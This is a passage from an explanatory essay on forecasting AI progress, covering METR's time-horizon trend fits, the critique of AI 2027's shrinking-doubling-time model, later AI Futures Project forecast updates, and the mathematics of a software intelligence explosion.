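Redefining the horizon can also make it infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The horizon is then the task length at which the model's success rate drops to the human rate. If the model's rate falls more slowly with task length than the human rate does, the two curves may never cross beyond the shortest tasks, and the horizon is infinite. This would be one of Ord's coordinate singularities, reached when a model matched METR's testers on tasks like METR's.

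### A plateau that should have begun

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to data ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They saw a possible plateau rather than the explosion described in the forum post. They estimated that the curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, was 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point lay far in the future.

They also proposed a mechanism. Training on ever more text with ever larger models made the base models better, and this source of progress began to run out. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. In the equation

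horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Because the two multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability levels off. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

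This explanation is sensible, but the fits give it little support. The equation has a mean squared error of 204 with logistic curves and 2,875 with exponential ones, compared with 340 for METR's plain exponential. But the exponential version becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could have scored at least as well as METR's curve. It did worse because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to match the pass and fail results, not to minimise this error. The comparison therefore has the same flaw as the one between their plain logistic and METR's line.

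Models released since then provide a better test. The logistic curve's published error is small enough that the curve must pass within about 20 minutes of METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 2 hours 42 minutes. By that point the curve is past its inflection point and so above half its ceiling, which means the ceiling can't be higher than about six hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours did not rule out the curve, because its interval reached down to five hours. A horizon of about a work week does rule it out, unless the new suite overstates the horizon by a factor of more than six.

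The two-part model allows more growth, but probably not enough. METR's seven-month doubling line reaches about six hours in July 2026, and the two-part forecast is close to it at that date. Both components are past their inflection points by then, so each can multiply the horizon by less than two, which limits it to roughly 24 hours.

Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was also plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were. They could also reply that a further breakthrough has occurred. Testing the mechanism that way would require measuring the components separately and defining a breakthrough in advance. Otherwise, a series of logistic curves can match exponential growth for as long as that growth continues.

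METR defends its use of an exponential curve on its website. The exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and METR has seen no slowdown that would call for a logistic curve. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve barely constrains the ceiling. That is a strong objection to any particular ceiling, including one of six hours, but it also means that a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling above the present data.

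### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared several shapes using the same fitting method. METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon, then fits a line through the estimates as if they were exact. Moss combined these stages in one Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible parameter values and updates it on the data. In it, each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random task-specific amount, and AI models' ability follows a trend over time.

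Moss tried four trends for ability. A linear trend makes the horizon grow exponentially, and a quadratic one makes it grow faster than that. A power law can do either, depending on its exponent, and a saturating trend levels off. All four fitted about equally well, with nearly identical errors and almost the same score for predicting results left out of the fit. Their forecasts were years apart:

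| Trend in ability | Mean date for a 1-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

The figure of 125 years comes from the *AI 2027* forecasters, who have used it as the horizon of a system that could automate coding. Each range in the table assumes that its trend is the right one. Someone unsure of the trend has to combine the ranges, which gives a much wider range and includes the possibility that the date never comes.

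Moss also fitted a trend with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the range he had assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the quadratic and saturating trends probably wouldn't fit the early models well. He expected a linear trend or a power law slightly above linear to fit best. Moss added the older models and found that the trends' scores still differed by only about three points. None of the four smooth trends fit the bend in the data shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet well. Moss thought a broken line might fit better but did not try one.

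Results from the new suite don't yet distinguish between the linear and quadratic trends either. By a rough calculation from Moss's dates, their forecasts for November 2026 differ by less than a factor of two, and METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The evidence is stronger against the saturating trend, because time horizons still show no sign of levelling off.

### How long are the tasks in real work?

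Moss also raised a problem with the 80% horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of attempts at a task of ordinary difficulty for its length. If a third of tasks of that length are much easier, with a 97% pass rate, and another third are much harder, with a 30% pass rate, the average is only 69%. The average reaches 80% only for shorter tasks. By the stricter definition, which uses this average, the best models of early 2026 had 80% horizons of about six minutes.

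People at METR disputed the size of the gap. They estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for tasks of ordinary difficulty and about five for all tasks. They argued that METR's curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks, because METR fits it to all of them together. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. He recalled being told that only about 60% of those estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

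More broadly, Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. In his view, the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

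In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam estimated the difference in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using success rates that OpenAI and Google had published for AI agents on tasks from the companies' own researchers. He calculates that the horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart from ECI scores gave 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high by his calculation. He adds that the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than in either forecast.

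Part of the gap comes from how METR measures hours. It times people who are new to a task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and says that someone already familiar with the project would be faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave the benchmark three or four times too high. His comparison also relies on converting ECI scores into horizons, but the conversion isn't the main cause of the gap, since METR's own chart gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours early in the year. METR had also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

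The slow growth is harder to accept, because it depends on the 80% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two groups of research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths, but the calculation shows how both descriptions can be true of the same agents.

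The curve became shallower between March and October, so long tasks improved much more than short ones. This may be because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hold down the success rate at every length. OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same real requests to separate these explanations.

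The agents' success at OpenAI also varied by kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. A company's average horizon can therefore change when its researchers assign different kinds of work, even if the agents stay the same.

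## The shrinking-doubling-time model in AI 2027

To get a date for automated AI research from METR's chart, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon is enough and how the curve will continue. The best-known forecast based on both choices appeared in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the story with several research supplements. One supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does AI-research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

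### What went into the model

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon, March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |

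The starting horizon is the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time. All horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real coding work, but raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real ones. He was very unsure of the ten-year figure, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years.

Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if growth is superexponential, and 10% more if it is slower than exponential. The simulation drew most inputs from ranges (2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling, for example), but it fixed the starting time horizon at 15 minutes and the change in each doubling time at 10%. It then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released.

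In the model, AI also speeds up research before a superhuman coder arrives. By the time it does, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI in Lifland's estimate, and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's, so even the "exponential" option accelerates. Both forecasters got a median date in 2027 from this model. After considering a second model and factors outside both, Lifland gave an overall median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028.

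### Forty-five months to infinity

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, infinitely many doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T/a months.

With T = 4.5 and a = 0.1, the total is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. With a = 0.05, the total is 90 months and the date is September 2032. With a = 0.15, the total is 30 months and the date is September 2027. For a = 0.1, the curve has the form C/(t* − t)^q with q about 6.6, whereas an ordinary hyperbola has q = 1. The horizon t months after March 2025 is then 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.6.

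The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach each required horizon, leaving out any speedup from AI research.

| Each doubling shorter by | 1.5 months | 10 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes more than two years longer on the exponential curve, but less than eight months longer on the 10% curve.

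The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum. This was a central point in the most detailed attack on the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. The critique noted that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach any required horizon before the end date. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the full simulation. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. That change delays a 1.5-month horizon by only about 15 months on the bare 10% curve, compared with more than 13 years on the exponential.

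Lifland answered that the chance of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon. He would have thought it much less likely for an AI that could only do tasks lasting nanoseconds. That is reasonable, but the curve itself doesn't link present ability to the end date, so the forecaster has to supply that link.

The end date also depends on the percentage staying fixed. If the doublings instead take 45/10, 45/11, 45/12 months and so on, the first four take 4.5, 4.1, 3.8 and 3.5 months, close to the 4.5, 4.1, 3.6 and 3.3 of the 10% rule. This growth is also superexponential, but the sum of the doubling times has no limit, so the horizon stays finite at every date. At 45 months, when the 10% curve reaches infinity, this horizon reaches ten years.

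### The past, and a graph that wasn't the model

titotal also ran the model backwards. According to its formula for research speedups, AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. With the speedups included, the median superexponential curve did not match METR's past data at all, and the "exponential" one matched only loosely.

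Much of this trouble came from the speedups. Without them, the 10% curve runs back from 15 minutes to about 1.6 seconds in early 2019, an average of eight months per doubling. METR's figure for 80% horizons over the same period was 7.5 months. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in the speedup formula that made the median date about nine months too early. Halfway between speeds of 1.1 and 8.5, the formula should have given 1.87 but gave 3.06. The intended formula also never falls below 1, however far back it runs, so it would have avoided most of the problem titotal raised about 2022.

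A closer fit to past data would not have settled the shape of the curve. titotal fitted the shrinking-doubling curve to METR's data and got a first doubling time of 4.6 months that shrank by 8.4% with each doubling, close to what the model assumed. A different accelerating curve, also with three parameters, fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 it gives a horizon of a few months, while the first gives an infinite one. titotal then drew six curves, each with some explanation for the data it fitted badly. The earliest reached Jurkovic's required horizon in mid-2026, and at least one never reached it.

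The graph most readers saw, beside the *AI 2027* story, showed a seventh curve. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander shared later versions and presented a new AI model's result as fitting the prediction. But the simulation had not produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that it was meant to give a rough sense of the model. Lifland then plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the original graph did not represent them.

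### Do longer tasks need new skills?

The main argument for shrinking doublings is that long tasks of different lengths require mostly the same general skills. Someone who completes a one-month project has to plan, keep track of the work and notice mistakes, and a two-month project mostly requires doing this for longer. An AI that learns these skills should therefore find the step from one month to two easier than the step from one day to two. Under the 10% rule, the later doubling takes about 63% as long as the earlier one.

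titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience. On this view a junior engineer doesn't become a senior one by doing junior work for longer, because the larger project calls for judgment that the smaller ones never taught. The problem may be worse for language models, which learn from examples, because far fewer examples exist of year-long projects than of short ones. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged part of this. They wrote that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, compared with people, so the human pattern might not carry over.

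The disagreement is about whether an AI has to train on year-long tasks to do them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a case where it may not have to. When software has a clear specification, an AI can write tests, find its own errors and keep going, so a mistake in the first week need not ruin the project. The article concludes that 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially. But it also says that AI still makes poor decisions on many other kinds of task and has trouble recognising that they are poor. General skills therefore seem to work at any task length only when a program can check the result.

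The best measurement within METR's range is evidence against this argument, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tenfold gains get harder for AI beyond 30 minutes. That doesn't refute the argument, which Lifland considers strongest at far longer horizons. He finds it likely that going from 100 years to 1,000 is much easier than going from one day to ten, but is less sure about going from one week to ten. Jurkovic's required horizon is only 1.5 months, or about six weeks, so the argument is weakest over the range that matters most for an early date.

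Lifland and Jurkovic also cited, among other reasons, that METR's horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) later described a similar speed-up, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Doubling times that keep shrinking would produce this pattern, but so would a single change to a faster exponential or a temporary boost from new training methods.

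Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, which would make the true trend even more superexponential. titotal replied that it would have the opposite effect. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and recent models only one month before theirs, correcting for the delay moves the older points back in time more than the recent ones, so recent progress is slower than it looks.

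Their last reason was that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, since it would beat people at tasks of every length. They were cautious about this in April 2025, because METR measures absolute success, and even a superhuman AI might fail more often on longer tasks. By December the AI Futures Project was using the argument to justify preferring a superexponential trend. But even if horizons eventually become infinite, they could grow exponentially all the way to ten years and shoot up only afterwards, too late to affect the forecast.

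### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied to titotal for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped the argument about release delays and apologised for the graph. They also agreed to explain that the "exponential" option accelerates. Lifland conceded that the choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible than his own.

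The forecasters defended using judgment where data were missing. The argument was sharpest over their second model, which began with a forecast of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The published write-up fitted a logistic curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. When titotal also fitted the curve's ceiling to the scores, the curve had almost levelled off already. Lifland replied, correctly, that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when reference solutions scored 1.0. But titotal was right that the scores had little influence on the forecast.

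Lifland argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it is also an assumption, and that the AI 2027 model was the least bad one available. At first he and Kokotajlo thought the critique would not move their median much, but Lifland later added that it might. Other defenders said the model was only a check that the story didn't break with existing trends. That check is weak, as titotal's six curves show, because a forecaster who can choose the function and its parameters can find a trend that fits almost any story. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuition.

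Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of the delay came from better accounting for diminishing returns to research. He also replaced the fixed 10% with a range, which added only about a month because a range centred near the old value mainly widens the forecast rather than shifting the median.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model on 31 December 2025. In the new model, the horizon depends on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, rather than directly on the date. Growth slows if companies run short of chips or researchers and accelerates if AI speeds up research. The model follows AI from full automation of coding to full automation of research and then to superintelligence.

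Both versions of the model assumed superexponential growth, but with Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the earlier version to December 2031 in the later one. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to help less before it can do all the coding. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the horizon trend and other inputs, from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from the computing power that experiments need.

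The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo calculated that a pure exponential would delay his date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. An *automated coder* is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. If horizons doubled every four months, as they had recently, the date was 2030, nearly the same as with shrinking doublings. Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the parameter for shrinking doublings could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and no superexponential growth in horizons. It still predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032, so a forecast of rapid automation doesn't require superexponential growth.

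| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland, horizon model) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 (Lifland, horizon model) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

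AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't use horizons, because disagreement over the shape of the horizon curve had led to such different dates. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an automated coder would correspond to about 20, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. All three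 methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is only modest support because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

The November change was the largest of the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They based the change on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and did not use the horizon curve.

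### How the forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* several times. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story, and in August it raised the estimate to 70% to 90%, depending on the measures. At 75% of the story's pace, the world in August 2026 was about where the story had placed it in April. The story correctly placed coding automation in early 2026, and its six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the measured seven months. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading companies' security was weaker than in the story. Public attention to AI had not risen in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it, and they called this their biggest error.

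If METR's estimate was right, the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario by November. The speedup is a different measure from the overall pace, so both grades can be correct. The forecasters graded their own work and changed the set of predictions along the way, but they published their misses.

A forecast that stayed closer to the long-run trend turned out too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the best 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March, after the release of Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The work-week horizon reported in November is at the top of her range. Expecting faster progress than the long-run trend was a good bet, and *AI 2027* deserves credit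 for making it in detail, though forecasters could have made the same bet with a steep exponential.

The median superexponential curve was far too high. By titotal's calculation, with Jurkovic's inputs and the speedups included, it reached an 80% horizon of 1.5 months in mid-2026 and ten years by the end of 2026. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, an 80% horizon of four hours. Even November's work-week horizon, at 50% success, is far below both of the curve's figures. The story stayed closer to events than the curve did, partly because its dates were not simply copied from the curve.

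Without the speedups, the 10% curve has not been ruled out. Its doublings average 3.6 months from March 2025 to November 2026, which matches the doubling time reported for METR's new tasks, although that figure describes 50% horizons and may cover a different period. An exponential that doubles every 3.6 months matches the figure equally well. Over the year to November 2027, the horizon grows about 10-fold on the exponential and about 74-fold on the curve. However, if AI keeps speeding up research, doublings could shrink that fast even if longer tasks get no easier. To test the original argument, METR would have to compare horizons with the research and computing power behind each model, as well as with its release date.

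## The returns threshold for a software intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project added AI's effect on research to a curve that was already accelerating. Other models start from that effect to calculate how much acceleration it could produce. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress speeds up without new chips. In the simplest model, growth explodes if r, the returns to software research, is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

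This threshold is better founded than a fitted hyperbola because it follows from a mechanism whose parts researchers can try to measure. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find preliminary evidence that fully automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

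### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The central equation comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. Two further parameters describe the returns:

- λ measures how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1 they make less than that, because they duplicate one another's work and are harder to coordinate.
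- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last.

With a fixed number of researchers, technology therefore grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed steady growth to a rising population, which kept supplying more researchers.

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the computational efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when A doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of compute, C, is fixed. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes

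dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

This is dA/dt = kA^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce and so multiplies its output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

If A initially grows at rate g, the singularity comes after time 1/((λ − β)g). Li and colleagues use g = 0.154 per month, a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table also shows when the percentage growth rate reaches ten times its starting value, and how much more efficient the software must be by then.

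| λ − β | Singularity after | Progress ten times as fast after | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | 15 months | 370-fold |
| 0.1 | 65 months | 58 months | 10-billion-fold |
| 0.01 | 54 years | 49 years | 10^100-fold |
| 0 or below | never | never | – |

Just above the threshold, progress speeds up very slowly. At λ − β = 0.1, the growth rate rises tenfold only after software can do ten billion times as much with the same chips, and physical limits would probably stop progress long before that. Over a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate doubles if λ − β is 0.1, rises by only 7% if it is 0.01, and halves if it is −0.1. The threshold sharply divides outcomes only if growth can continue forever, so a forecaster needs to know how far r is from 1 as well as which side it is on.

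Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which correspond to the table's first row. Each doubling then takes about 0.76 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. The formula goes to infinity less than two months later. The table's date is a little earlier because growth there already accelerates during the first doubling. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, and they accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Their tenfold speedup requires r to stay high for only nine doublings, a 512-fold gain in efficiency.

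AI does not yet do all the research. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Any acceleration at Anthropic so far therefore comes from partial automation, which can speed up research whatever the value of r.

Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He considers this something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

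### How researchers estimate r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare growth rates. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at constant rates, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles 1.4 times for every doubling of effort, r is 1.4.

Epoch AI's estimates of r for several areas of software fall on both sides of 1. Whitfill and Wu describe this evidence as imperfect and mixed. Chan and colleagues use historical estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article about their paper. They give a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for one estimate.

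Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the wide range to the lack of good data on research effort. For language models, Epoch's researchers counted published papers on natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other parts of AI. Such an error can move r across the threshold. If effort grew 50% faster than the count of papers, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.93.

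The model may also be wrong, because compute has grown along with the number of researchers. Using data on AI laboratories, Ho and Whitfill put growth at 1.1 for software, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for research compute. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. A rough calculation from these figures produces three quite different values:

- Counting researchers as the only input gives r = 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.
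- Counting both inputs gives about 0.96.
- If compute then stops growing, as in a software-only explosion, only the researchers' third of the effort can increase. The effective returns fall to about 0.3.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that accounting for compute lowers the estimated returns by a factor of about three, to below 1. They propose replacing such historical estimates with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and testing how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data.

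Simulations have the same inputs and so the same weakness. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) models a mixture of human and AI labour in which the AI share rises as AI becomes more efficient. A commenter on the forum version worried that the paper's formal presentation would lead readers to mistake crude estimates for evidence. The commenter agreed that the function and its parameters were simple, but not that estimating the parameter values was. This is a fair criticism. A simulation is useful for turning a range of values for r into a range of outcomes, but it can't narrow the range for r.

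Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is more pessimistic than any of these estimates. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### Long waits near the threshold

To estimate when the singularity would occur, Li and colleagues gave r a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic axis) that matches the interval from 0.727 to 2.094, and kept β at 1.01. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

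The long waits come from values of r just above 1. The wait is 1/((λ − β)g), so halving the distance from the threshold doubles the wait. The chance of waiting longer than t therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the average wait is infinite, even among cases in which the singularity is certain to come. A forecaster who believed this distribution could still give a median date.

If we include the cases with r below 1, the chance of a singularity within 18 months is about 37%, and the chance of none within five years is about the same. Li and colleagues warn that this calculation illustrates the mathematics and does not validate the interval. They also leave out compute bottlenecks.

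Even knowing r exactly would not fix the date if progress came in large steps. In Li and colleagues' model, the random timing of improvements leaves the threshold at r = 1 but spreads out the possible dates. With λ − β = 0.39 and improvements that each double A, the singularity arrives after 10 to 32 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement raises A by only 1%, the range narrows to 15.5 to 18 months.

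### What λ above 1 could mean

The value of 1.40 for λ is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas in Jones's theory, researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Ord's version of the equation and Whitfill and Wu's model both cap λ at 1.

Steady growth can't show whether λ is really that high, since it reveals only the ratio of λ to β. The following pairs all have an r of about 1.386 and would fit a steady trend equally well, but they give different dates:

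| λ | β | λ − β | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 | 33 months |

To separate λ from β, researchers would need data on how progress responded when effort rose or fell unusually quickly. Keeping λ within the theory's limit delays the singularity by at least six months without changing r.

A λ above 1 could be explained in at least two ways. An estimate that counts only staff will attribute to them progress that came from extra compute, which inflates λ. This would weaken the case for an explosion on fixed compute. Alternatively, better software might make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. If effective labour rises in proportion to A^1.4, a λ of 1 leads to the same equation as a λ of 1.4. However, the historical data provide little evidence about this effect, because they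 describe human researchers, who did not become more capable each time AI software improved.

Evidence on AI agents suggests that λ may be lower for them in at least some kinds of work. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. They solve many problems faster, but on harder problems the gain from adding more agents often shrinks very quickly and may fall to zero. Extrapolated to a billion agents, the measured gains are orders of magnitude below what models of an intelligence explosion assume.

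This evidence is relevant but incomplete. A company can give its agents thousands of different research questions, which should involve less duplication than one question that they all share. Large numbers of agents may also help with some very hard problems. Introducing Naam's essay, the blogger Noah Smith says that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

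### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If automation multiplies the researchers but not the chips, many researchers may have to wait for results. They could reduce the wait by choosing experiments more carefully or trying ideas at small scale first, but they may still have to test the best ideas at full scale.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a firm that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both inputs into an equation like Jones's and worked out when it explodes with compute fixed. In the notation used here, with γ for the weight of compute in research, their conditions are:

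| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 (substitutes) | r above 1 |
| σ = 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| σ below 1 (complements) | β below 0 |

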